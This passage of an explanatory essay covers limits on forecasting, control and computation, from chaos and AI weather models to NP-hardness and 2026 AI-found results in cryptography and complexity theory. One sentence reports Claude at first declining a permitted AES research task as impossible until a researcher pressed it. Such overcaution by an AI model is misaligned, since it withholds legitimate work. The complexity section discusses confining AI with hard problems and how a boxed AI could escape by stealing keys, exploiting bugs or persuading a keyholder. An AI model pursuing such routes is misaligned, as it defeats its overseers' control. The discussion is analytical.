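There is another explanation, which is that the adjustments compensate for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network, the error at four days fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. (It could also use only part of the adjusted information, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.)

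In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the model instead, which reduced the errors by a similar amount. A good fit to past weather therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model caused the errors, and the gain in the earlier experiment can't be attributed to correcting either one. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. This is a promising way to find real errors in the starting state, though it still requires knowing what weather followed.

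In physics-based models, very small disturbances grow explosively, as Lorenz argued. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason for caution by finding that neural weather models, though also chaotic, lack this explosive early growth. The paper traces the difference to coarse-graining, since the training data leave out small, fast motion.

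A coarse model can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without also reproducing their fast-growing errors. One test used a standard set of equations in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well. Networks trained on everything reproduced the explosive growth of errors, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The AI weather model Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24, six, three or one hours at a time. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the one-hour version.

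This helps forecasters, but it makes neural models poorly suited to measuring how predictable the atmosphere is. Slow error growth in GraphCast could come from the atmosphere itself or from what the model's training data omit. Vonich and Hakim's interpretation remains possible after the comparison with real weather, but no one has yet found the right starting state without hindsight. The two-week limit therefore still holds in practice for forecasting the weather on a particular day, although its explanation is less certain than it was.

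Average conditions can be usefully predicted further ahead. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural models have begun to rival physics-based ones at probabilistic forecasts about a month ahead. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 years of weather generated by another model. It forecasts weeks ahead in a single step, with skill comparable to the European forecasting centre's system. Neural models can still do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which the training data don't contain.

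Running a weather model for longer doesn't by itself extend how far ahead it can predict accurately. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine neural models for a simulated year. Unstable models blew up, drifted or lost the seasonal cycle. Stable ones produced distinct weather trajectories from different starting states, but simulating plausible weather for next March is much easier than predicting the actual weather.

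### Systems that no method can learn from data

A forecaster may have to learn a system's rules from observations. In 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that researchers there and at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had found problems that even the most powerful AI cannot reliably solve, however much data it gets.

The result comes from Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, which Nature Communications published in 2026. It concerns the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of a system, rather than its state, change from one step to the next. This makes it possible to break complicated behaviour into simpler patterns, each of which grows, fades or oscillates at its own rate. The set of these rates is the operator's spectrum, and the task is to learn it from pairs of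 observations taken one step apart.

Colbrook and colleagues prove that, for certain broad classes of system, no sequence of methods converges to the correct spectrum for every system in the class as the data increase without limit. Randomised methods can't be guaranteed more than a 50% chance of doing so. A method may fail because it can't tell when it has averaged over enough data, or because it can't distinguish temporary from permanent behaviour.

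The theorem is narrower than the university's announcement suggests, which connects it with chaos and even with chatbots that invent facts. One of the classes it covers consists of smooth, reversible rules that move points along a line segment. Under such a rule, every point ends up approaching a fixed position or alternating between two. A superintelligence could easily forecast many of these systems. The difficulty is finding one method guaranteed to recover the spectrum for all of them. The 50% limit applies to that guarantee, and it does not mean that forecasts of a given system are no better than chance.

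Colbrook and colleagues give a method that provides the guarantee for any system that preserves volume, as a frictionless pendulum does, if the user also knows a limit on how sharply nearby states can separate in one step. It also gives error bounds. Some other problems can be solved if the user lets one kind of data grow without limit before increasing another.

Applied to satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021, the approach revealed a slowly fading pattern, concentrated in the Barents and Kara Seas, that earlier analysis had missed. It also predicted where ice would be two to six months ahead better than both a leading neural network and the European centre's physics-based model, after training on a laptop in under a second. The work therefore supports a limit on learning without assumptions much more than a limit on learning about real systems, which people usually know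 something about already.

### Control beyond the horizon

Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, but with practice most people can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand whenever it starts to tip. Because they keep checking the broom's position, they only need to predict its movement a fraction of a second ahead.

The same would be true of the pinball if the player could act between bounces. A device could measure the ball's path to within 1 mm after each bounce and push the ball back towards the intended path. The 1 mm error would grow to 5 mm by the next disc, and the device would then measure again and correct it back to 1 mm. It could repeat this indefinitely, even though its measurement error is 10 million times the width of an atom.

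To get 1,000 bounces from a single launch, the player would need to reduce the initial error by a factor of 5¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 699 digits. Specifying a position that precisely takes about 2,322 bits beyond the precision needed at the end, which no single measurement could provide. With feedback, the device needs the same total over 1,000 bounces, but it gets about 2.3 bits from an easy measurement at each bounce.

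Heninger's claim that one cannot plan to do consistently well without predicting what will happen is therefore not true in general, though it holds for a pinball player who launches the ball and then only watches.

### How much measurement control requires

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a measurement can contribute to control. They measure uncertainty about a system by its entropy, which for n equally likely states is log₂ n bits. Keeping a system in a chosen state requires reducing its entropy, but that isn't enough on its own, since a ball can be reliably in the wrong place.

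They compare a controller that acts without looking, which engineers call open-loop, with one that measures the system first, which they call closed-loop. The bound is:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that the controller achieves with measurement, and ΔH_open is the greatest reduction possible without measurement. I(X;C) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that the controller C has about the state X. Each bit of information from measurement therefore gives at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

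For example, suppose a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and the controller can only turn it over or leave it. Without looking, the controller can't make heads more likely, so ΔH_open is zero. If it looks, it gains one bit of information and can always produce heads, which removes the one bit of uncertainty. If it could instead swap the coin for one with two heads, it could remove that bit without looking.

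In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows by itself. If errors in a ball's estimated position grow fivefold at each step, a region of uncertainty 1 mm wide becomes 5 mm wide. To get back to 1 mm, the controller has to know which fifth of the region contains the ball, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If it receives fewer bits per step, its uncertainty keeps growing and it must eventually lose track of the ball, however it uses those bits.

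Control engineers call the general result the data-rate theorem. To keep an unstable linear system within bounds, the controller must receive information at least as fast as the system generates uncertainty. That rate, in bits per step, is the sum of log₂ of the growth factor over every direction in which errors grow. The minimum is an average, so it need not be a whole number of bits per step. Three bounces multiply the error by 125, and seven yes-or-no answers distinguish 128 possibilities, so seven bits every three bounces are just enough. Random disturbances raise the requirement.

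A cheap camera supplies far more than 2.3 bits per bounce, so the amount of information is hardly a constraint for a single ball. The speed and strength of the response matter more. In the atmosphere, however, errors grow in a huge number of directions at once, and the bits needed to correct them all add up.

A controller meant to change only one feature of a system doesn't have to track everything in it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies this idea to turbulent flow along a wall. The controller reduces drag by opposing the fluid's motion at the wall, so it can leave most of the swirling elsewhere alone.

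The minimum of 2.3 bits also assumes that errors grow fivefold whatever the controller does, but a controller can sometimes change how fast they grow. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays upright without a sensor if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. A groove in the pinball table would also guide the ball without any measurement. People deal with most weather in this way, for example by building roofs, which keep rain out whether or not anyone predicted it.

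### Steering with small nudges

In chaotic systems, small changes have large effects, which makes prediction difficult but can make control possible with little effort. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with tiny adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to many repeating patterns but never settles into one, because each is unstable. The method is to choose a pattern, wait until the system comes near it, and nudge the system back each time it begins to leave.

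In a simple model of an animal population, if x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's is rx(1 − x), where r is a growth rate that a manager can adjust slightly. When r is 3.9, the population varies chaotically from year to year. A population of 0.7436 would stay the same forever, but a small deviation from that value grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year and alternates between above and below it.

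Suppose the population drifts to 0.7486, which is 0.005 too high. Without a correction, it would be almost 0.010 too low the following year, and further off after that. If the manager raises r by 0.05 for that one year, an increase of just over 1%, the error shrinks to about 0.0002. The manager can then make a far smaller correction the following year, and never forecasts more than a year ahead.

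If the manager can change r by no more than 0.05, the method works only when the population is already within about 0.005 of the target. Reaching that range by chance could take about 100 years, and a manager with half as much influence would have to wait about twice as long. Researchers have therefore also studied how to bring a system close to a chosen state, which the review *The control of chaos* calls the targeting problem.

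Ott and colleagues pointed out that the method doesn't require equations for the system, because the controller can learn what it needs from past behaviour. William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano confirmed this on a physical system later in 1990 (cited in *Controlling chaos*, Physics Today). They switched the system between two unstable patterns at will, holding it near each one.

Small nudges are useful for controlling a chaotic system when the controller can see their effects and correct them soon afterwards. An optimiser cannot steer every chaotic system wherever it wants with one tiny push, because it would need to know the system's path too precisely. Moving the pinball by an atom's width at launch moves it by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, but choosing a useful direction for that push requires knowing the ball's path to within an atom's width. Similarly, if a butterfly can cause a storm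 by flapping its wings, another flap might prevent one, but the butterfly cannot tell which flap will do which.

### What one bit of observation can unlock

A single bit of observation can sometimes unlock more than one bit of optimisation, although Touchette and Lloyd's bound might suggest that a little information can only produce a little control. John Wentworth at first conjectured a similar one-for-one limit, but then found a counterexample.

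Suppose a random 50-bit password locks a million on-off switches. An agent gets one guess and can set every switch if it is right. Without any information about the password, its chance of being right is 1 in 2⁵⁰, so it can expect to control only about a billionth of a bit. If it has seen the password, it controls a million bits, one per switch. The 50 bits it observed multiply its expected control by 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

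Each bit of the password that the agent learns doubles its chance of getting in and therefore its expected control. The last bit adds the most, because an agent that knows the other 49 has an even chance of getting in and so controls 500,000 bits on average, and learning the last bit adds another 500,000. Wentworth suspects that one bit can at most roughly double an agent's control, except in cases like the coin under the cup, where it takes the agent from no control to some.

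This result is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because the two use different baselines. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, ΔH_open is the most entropy a controller can remove without measuring, across all starting distributions of states. These include distributions in which the password is one the controller already has. It could then set all million switches without measuring, so the theorem allows a controller that reads the password to remove a million bits plus 50. Wentworth compares the informed agent with one that doesn't know the password.

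The two results are useful in different cases. When a system continually generates new uncertainty, as the pinball does, a controller has to keep acquiring information to keep it stable. When somebody has already built a mechanism that responds to a small key, a few bits can have an enormous effect. That effect depends on the mechanism, so an agent that doesn't find one can't amplify its information in this way.

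### Avoiding the chaotic parts of the table

Some people are much better than others at real pinball, even though chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's bounces off the discs. Heninger explains that skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, take aim, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They score mostly from parts of the table where the ball's motion is predictable, and keep it away from the discs when they can.

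Critics replied that this concession defeats the argument about skill. The calculation of 12 bounces applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it can't be used to infer the highest score a player can reach. Good players would use the same ramp whether the horizon were eight bounces or 20. A player who cared only about the score might also guide the ball with a magnet or open the machine.

The critics are right that skilled pinball players can avoid chaos, but this works only if a predictable route leads to the goal. If all the points were among the discs, the best player could do little better than a lucky beginner. Heninger notes that some ramps release extra balls after several uses, and guesses that designers do this to bring back the chaos that skilled players have removed. Outside pinball, people may also change a system to frustrate a particular player, which doesn't happen in nature.

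### When feedback fails

Feedback can fail because the sensors are slow. Suppose each bounce knocks the ball off course by a random 0.1 mm. The error from one knock grows to 12.5 mm if the correction comes three bounces later, and to 62.5 mm, wider than a disc, if it comes four bounces later. A sharper camera can't help, because it took its last image before the knock. If the delay comes only from calculating and applying the correction, the controller can plan ahead. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) work out each nudge one or more cycles before the system needs it. In the pinball example, though, each extra bounce of delay requires a measurement five times as precise.

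Weak actuators cause a different kind of failure. A device that can shift the ball by at most 2 mm per bounce can contain an error of 0.5 mm, because the error grows to 2.5 mm and the device can push it back to 0.5 mm. An error of 0.6 mm grows to 3 mm, which the device can reduce only to 1 mm. Even if the device keeps pushing as hard as it can, the error is 3 mm after the next bounce and 13 mm after the one following. Once the error exceeds 0.5 mm, the device can't stop it growing, even with perfect knowledge of the ball's position.

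Some actions can't be corrected once they begin. A player who launches the ball on a table without flippers can predict only the 12 bounces given by the horizon formula. Practising on an identical table would teach the player the rules but not the atom-sized details of the real launch. The optimiser can sometimes divide a large action into small ones and check each result, as a doctor does by starting a patient on a low dose. It can't do this when the action works only if it happens all at once.

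An opponent who responds is harder to deal with than a pinball, because they can create uncertainty on purpose. Suppose that after each bounce an opponent picks at random among four shoves that send the ball to separate places. This adds two bits to the 2.3 the device already needs. The opponent can also wait until the device has committed to a correction, or cover the camera.

A fast controller may not need to predict an opponent's moves at all. A robot hand at the University of Tokyo wins rock-paper-scissors every time by watching the human hand with a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape within milliseconds. Choosing moves at random is the best defence against an opponent who predicts, but it is useless against one who sees the move before responding. The human player could still win by blocking the camera, because the robot depends on seeing the hand.

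## Hard problems and complexity theory

Finding the shortest route for a delivery van is difficult because there are so many possible routes, even when every distance is known exactly and nothing about the problem is chaotic. A van on a round trip through n places, including its depot, has n − 1 choices for the first leg, n − 2 for the second, and so on. This counts every loop twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different routes. The table shows how long a computer would take to compare them all at a billion routes a second.

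| Places | Routes | Time to compare them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 15 | 44 billion | 44 seconds |
| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 years |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 million years |
| 30 | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | 140 trillion years |

A faster method, from 1962, avoids working out the same stretch twice. For each group of places, it records the shortest route through the group that ends at each member. It takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n places, so each extra place still roughly doubles the work. At a billion steps a second, 30 places would take about 16 minutes and 60 would take about 130,000 years.

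### Quick to check, slow to solve

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Is there a round trip of under 1,000 km?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether NP contains any others.

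A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) gives the example of finding a path through a network that visits every point just once. A fast method for finding shortest routes would also solve the round-trip version of this problem. Suppose the points are towns, and the distance is 1 km between towns that a road joins directly and 2 km between all other pairs. The shortest round trip through n towns is then n km long exactly when some round trip uses only real roads.

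Most researchers suspect that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it. The question was still open on 29 November 2026, when Ya Libnan republished an Axios story about it, *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026).

### From hard problems to weak AI

Some people argue that hardness will prevent AI from becoming much more capable than humans. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument in order to reject it. In outline:

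1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces, such as planning and proving theorems, are NP-hard or worse.
2. Any agent can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs AI. If designing a mind of intelligence x takes an effort of x², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind of level √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own level. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. Naam's model also holds computing power fixed, but an AI might acquire more.

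Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, proposes framing the debate in terms of hardness instead of intelligence. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, objects that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition, whereas hardness is technically defined and applies to every solver, however clever. Adams expects a superintelligence to face intractable problems everywhere, just as people do. Developers could also deliberately use hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers already use them against eavesdroppers.

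Defining hardness by the problem has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the solver, but for the same reason it can't be used to compare solvers. One chess player can beat another every time, even though both face the same enormous game. Adams also asks anyone proposing extreme measures against AI to support them with a formal theory as rigorous as complexity theory. Adams's own reassurance would fail that standard, because no theorem shows that the existence of hard problems prevents an AI from escaping.

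### Typical problems and good-enough answers

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some maps, but companies may not use any of those maps. Gwern reports that programs have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 places. They do this by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. For example, if every route that uses a certain road must be longer than one already found, the program can discard all of them.

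A planner that accepts a slightly longer route than the shortest can handle many more stops. One simple method starts with any route, finds two legs that cross, and reconnects their four ends so that they don't, which always shortens a route made of straight lines. By 2007, researchers using far more refined methods had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, equivalent to less than half a kilometre on a 1,000 km route.

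They could know this without finding the shortest route, because a lower limit on its length is easier to find. For example, every place on a round trip connects to two others, so adding up the two shortest links at every place and halving the total gives a length that no route can be shorter than. If that limit is 990 km and the planner has a route of 1,000 km, the route is at most about 1% longer than the shortest one.

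Approximation also has proven limits. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three ways to meet it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Setting the variables by coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average, since a condition fails only if all three ways do. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a share noticeably above seven-eighths for every puzzle whose conditions can all be met. This is another worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out solving particular puzzles quickly. Gwern cites a planning problem, translated into a logic puzzle with nearly 20 million variables, that a program solved in 14.5 seconds.

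The solver can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way around can follow lines painted on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, argues more generally that hardness results concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, while an AI may only need to solve one case or find a way around it. A comment on the post gives the example of engines and computer processors, which people design even though trying every arrangement of parts would take an astronomical amount of time. This is good evidence that design in general is feasible, though it doesn't rule out particular designs that nobody could find.

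### Faster machines and small advantages

Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, not how fast a particular machine does it. Gwern therefore argues that better programs, specialised chips and more hardware could give an AI a large advantage, even if it faces the same growth as people do. The size of the advantage depends on that growth. If the work grows as n³, a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle problems ten times as large. If the work doubles with each additional place, the same machine can add only about ten places, so speed helps little, as with the combination lock. The argument from faster hardware is therefore weakest for the exponentially hard problems that the original argument is about, even without any limits on energy.

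Gwern's argument about rewards is stronger. In competition, a small advantage in each decision can be enough to win nearly every time. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the 2016 version of the program Komodo would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. In business, if a delivery company spends 97 of every 100 dollars it takes in, a 1% cut in costs raises its profit by almost a third.

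Programs play Go and chess far better than any person, though nobody has solved either game completely. Both are among the hard problems that people cite as barriers to AI. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, and that "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

### Problems that are hard in practice

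A complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent responded to the essay in an online discussion. The researcher accepted the usual objections about worst cases and unproved assumptions, but argued that many problems are also hard in practice and that there are theoretical reasons to expect them to stay hard. One example is working out who would win from a random Go position with perfect play. A computer the size of the galaxy might not finish before the end of the universe. The researcher agreed with Aaronson that this difficulty wouldn't protect a human opponent, who can't solve the problem either.

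Cryptography is a better example, because there the defenders choose the problem. The researcher imagined two people whose machines are joined by a wire and built only to edit and encrypt text. An eavesdropper would have to break the encryption or get to one of the machines, and a superintelligence might be able to do neither. Gwern answered that spies seldom attack encryption directly, and instead steal keys, exploit software bugs, or read the message on the recipient's laptop. Lazygraduatestudent replied that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people then know what to guard.

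Both are right about different things. Hard problems can keep a message secret from any intelligence, as long as the machines at each end are secure. But most of what people would want to prevent a dangerous AI from doing doesn't involve decoding messages. The kind of box Adams proposes would also fail if the AI persuaded someone with the key to open it.

In the rejoinder, the researcher also suggested that designing better AI might be one of the hard problems. In that case, an AI as capable as its designers might take 100 years to make its successor twice as good. No theorem rules this out. The researcher also thought that building a general AI at all might take centuries or even millennia, which looks much less likely now than it did then.

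### Averaging over every possible problem

Another argument against general intelligence uses the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. A searcher can open two boxes. If the first has a coin, four arrangements remain, and the second box has a coin in two of them. The same is true if the first is empty. So whatever rule the searcher uses to choose boxes, it finds an average of one coin over the eight arrangements.

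David Wolpert and William Macready published a general version of this result in 1997. They showed that all search methods that never try an option twice, including random choice, do equally well when averaged over every way of assigning values to options. This holds for any finite set of options with a finite set of possible values.

This means that no system can be good at solving problems in general, but only if "in general" means across all logically possible problems with equal weight. Almost all of those problems are noise, with no pattern that anyone could describe briefly. A rule that answers yes or no to each string of 30 binary digits needs over a billion bits to write out in full. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so such programs can reproduce less than one in 2^1,000,000,000 of the possible rules.

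In the physical world, though, nearby places tend to be alike. The ground one step from a hilltop is usually almost as high as the hilltop, so walking uphill is a good way to find high ground. If the height of every square metre were independent of its neighbours, walking uphill would be useless. Coins that fall out of somebody's pocket also tend to land near one another, so it makes sense to search near the first one you find.

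The theorem shows that a search method gets its advantage from structure in the problem. An opponent who can remove that structure, for instance by choosing a lock's combination at random, can remove the advantage. The theorem does not prevent an AI from doing better than chance at the problems it meets, since it applies equally to people, and engineers and doctors do better than chance at theirs.

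### What a language model can compute

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim to have found a much tighter limit that applies to language models. A model represents each token as a list of d numbers and compares every token in its input with the others, so Sikka and Sikka estimate that processing N tokens takes about N² × d operations. This number doesn't depend on the question's difficulty. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations when they gave it 17-token prompts. They conclude that a model, or an agent that uses one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt of length N contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is less than N. Geekweek's *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność*, a Polish news report, presented this as mathematical proof that AI can't grow indefinitely.

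The paper is right that a computation can't finish in fewer steps than it needs, and that one pass through a model has a fixed number of steps. But the theorem doesn't follow, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. A prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. By the paper's own formula, the model has enough operations. It may well still get the product wrong, but not because it has too few steps.

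The limit is also much looser than it sounds, because a budget of 109 billion operations covers n³ steps for any n up to about 4,780.

Sikka and Sikka add that agents can't reliably check one another's work, because checking a hard task is often at least as hard as doing it. Their example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes if no shortcuts are allowed. Programs that use shortcuts have solved maps with 85,900 places. Checking can also take much less computation than doing the task. To test whether a table C is the product of A and B, one can multiply by a random column x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so it passes ten independent tests less than once in 1,000. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the ten tests take about 30 million multiplications, while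 repeating the calculation by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

A model can also do more computation than a single pass allows by writing out its reasoning, as it could with Rule 110. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because the model's basic operation remains as limited as before. But that is true of any computer, and computers do long calculations by repeating simple operations. Sikka and Sikka argue more convincingly that models can't write enough tokens for many tasks. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves. Even at one token a move, the full list would exceed a limit of a million tokens, and a person writing one move a second would need 12 days to finish it.

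An outside tool removes this obstacle, because a program of a few lines can list every move. Sikka and Sikka accept that systems with several components can do more than a single model. But the task itself remains hard even with a tool. A program that compares every route through 30 places will take 140 trillion years, regardless of who wrote it.

Failing to solve a problem is also different from hallucinating, since a model can answer that it doesn't know. A separate theorem, however, implies that every language model gives false answers to infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) disputes the theorem's practical importance. A model that failed only on prompts consisting entirely of the letter "a" would fail on infinitely many inputs, but almost no user would notice.

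### Assumed limits that gave way in 2026

Many problems are called hard only because no fast method for solving them is known, and in 2026 AI systems found several such methods. One concerned HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist even quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found an overlooked symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

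For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the time needed falls from 585 years to under five minutes. The attack still takes exponential time, so the underlying problem remains hard, but the designers had misjudged how large the keys had to be. Doubling the length of the keys restores the original security, but it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal.

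The model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and the full cipher remains unbroken. The attack is useless in practice because the attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing encrypted. At first Claude wouldn't attempt the problem because it considered any improvement impossible, and a researcher had to press it to continue.

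Adams wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. By late November, Aaronson was "virtually certain" that at least one leading laboratory had important unpublished results, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. The same article notes that there is no public evidence that the main encryption systems are broken. Anthropic said in July that the HAWK attack didn't affect other quantum-resistant schemes. Headlines collected by AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* in early December mention newer findings by Anthropic about flaws in quantum-resistant cryptography, so the July statement may now be incomplete.

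In October, OpenAI disproved a more basic assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in subexponential time. Anthropic published its own disproof within hours.

Subexponential growth can still be very fast. With 10,000 variables, an exponential method that takes 2^(n/10) steps needs about 10³⁰¹ steps, a subexponential one that takes 2^√n needs about 10³⁰, and one that takes n³ needs only 10¹². These formulas are only illustrations, but they show why the disproof left P versus NP open. Anthropic's paper makes no claim about solving such puzzles in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, and OpenAI was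 reasonably confident that its result didn't break encryption. The disproof has a larger effect on theory, because researchers had derived limits for hundreds of other problems from the hypothesis, and those derivations no longer establish the limits.

### A limit on one method

Linear programming shows that a problem can be easy even when one method for solving it has limits. Suppose a bakery wants the most profitable mix of products from a fixed supply of flour and oven time. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method moves along the edges from one corner to a better one. In the 1970s, mathematicians built cases in which a standard version of the method visits every corner, and a problem with 50 variables can have about a thousand trillion corners. Yet Huiberts (2026), in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what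 theory can learn from practice*, describes the method as much faster than theory can explain.

Other methods were known to run in polynomial time, but their number of steps could also depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Kafer (2025), in *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex*, calls this the weak sense of polynomial time. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. In a post that month, Sophie Huiberts called finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

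The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a shape. OpenAI disproved it at the same time. On some shapes, therefore, even the shortest walk between two corners can take more steps than any fixed power of the problem's size. No intelligence can shorten that walk, but the new algorithm solves the problem without taking it.

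### Limits with proofs

The strongest new limit concerns two quantities calculated from a table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that with 13 rows and columns, each formula has more than six billion terms. The determinant has a shortcut, in which terms cancel. For a table with 50 rows, the shortcut takes about 42,000 multiplications and divisions, while the best general methods for the permanent take tens of quadrillions of steps.

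In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. For more than 40 years, the best proved minimum number of steps for a table with m rows grew only about as fast as m² log m, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved the conjecture, so any general method for computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications must take a number of steps that eventually exceeds every fixed power of m.

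No future system, however capable, will get around this theorem. But it covers only methods that use those operations to calculate the permanent exactly for every kind of table. If all the entries are positive or zero, randomised methods can quickly approximate the permanent as closely as desired. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, addition and subtraction are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is just as easy to compute.

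The day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI also settled how fast anyone can multiply two large tables of numbers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the work for tables with n rows grows as n^2.25 and that no method can improve on that exponent. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying tables with 10,000 rows takes 10¹² steps with the schoolbook method, about 3 × 10⁹ with the best exponent known before, and 10⁹ with the new one. Training neural networks consists largely of such multiplications, so the proof limits how much cheaper faster multiplication can make AI, and that limit is fairly close to what people had already achieved.

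Another proof limits how much quantum computers can help. They can be exponentially faster than ordinary computers when data contain a suitable hidden pattern, but Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that the advantage is never exponential on random data. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved this in November with an unreleased Anthropic model. Unlike most hardness results, the result applies to typical inputs and not just the worst ones.

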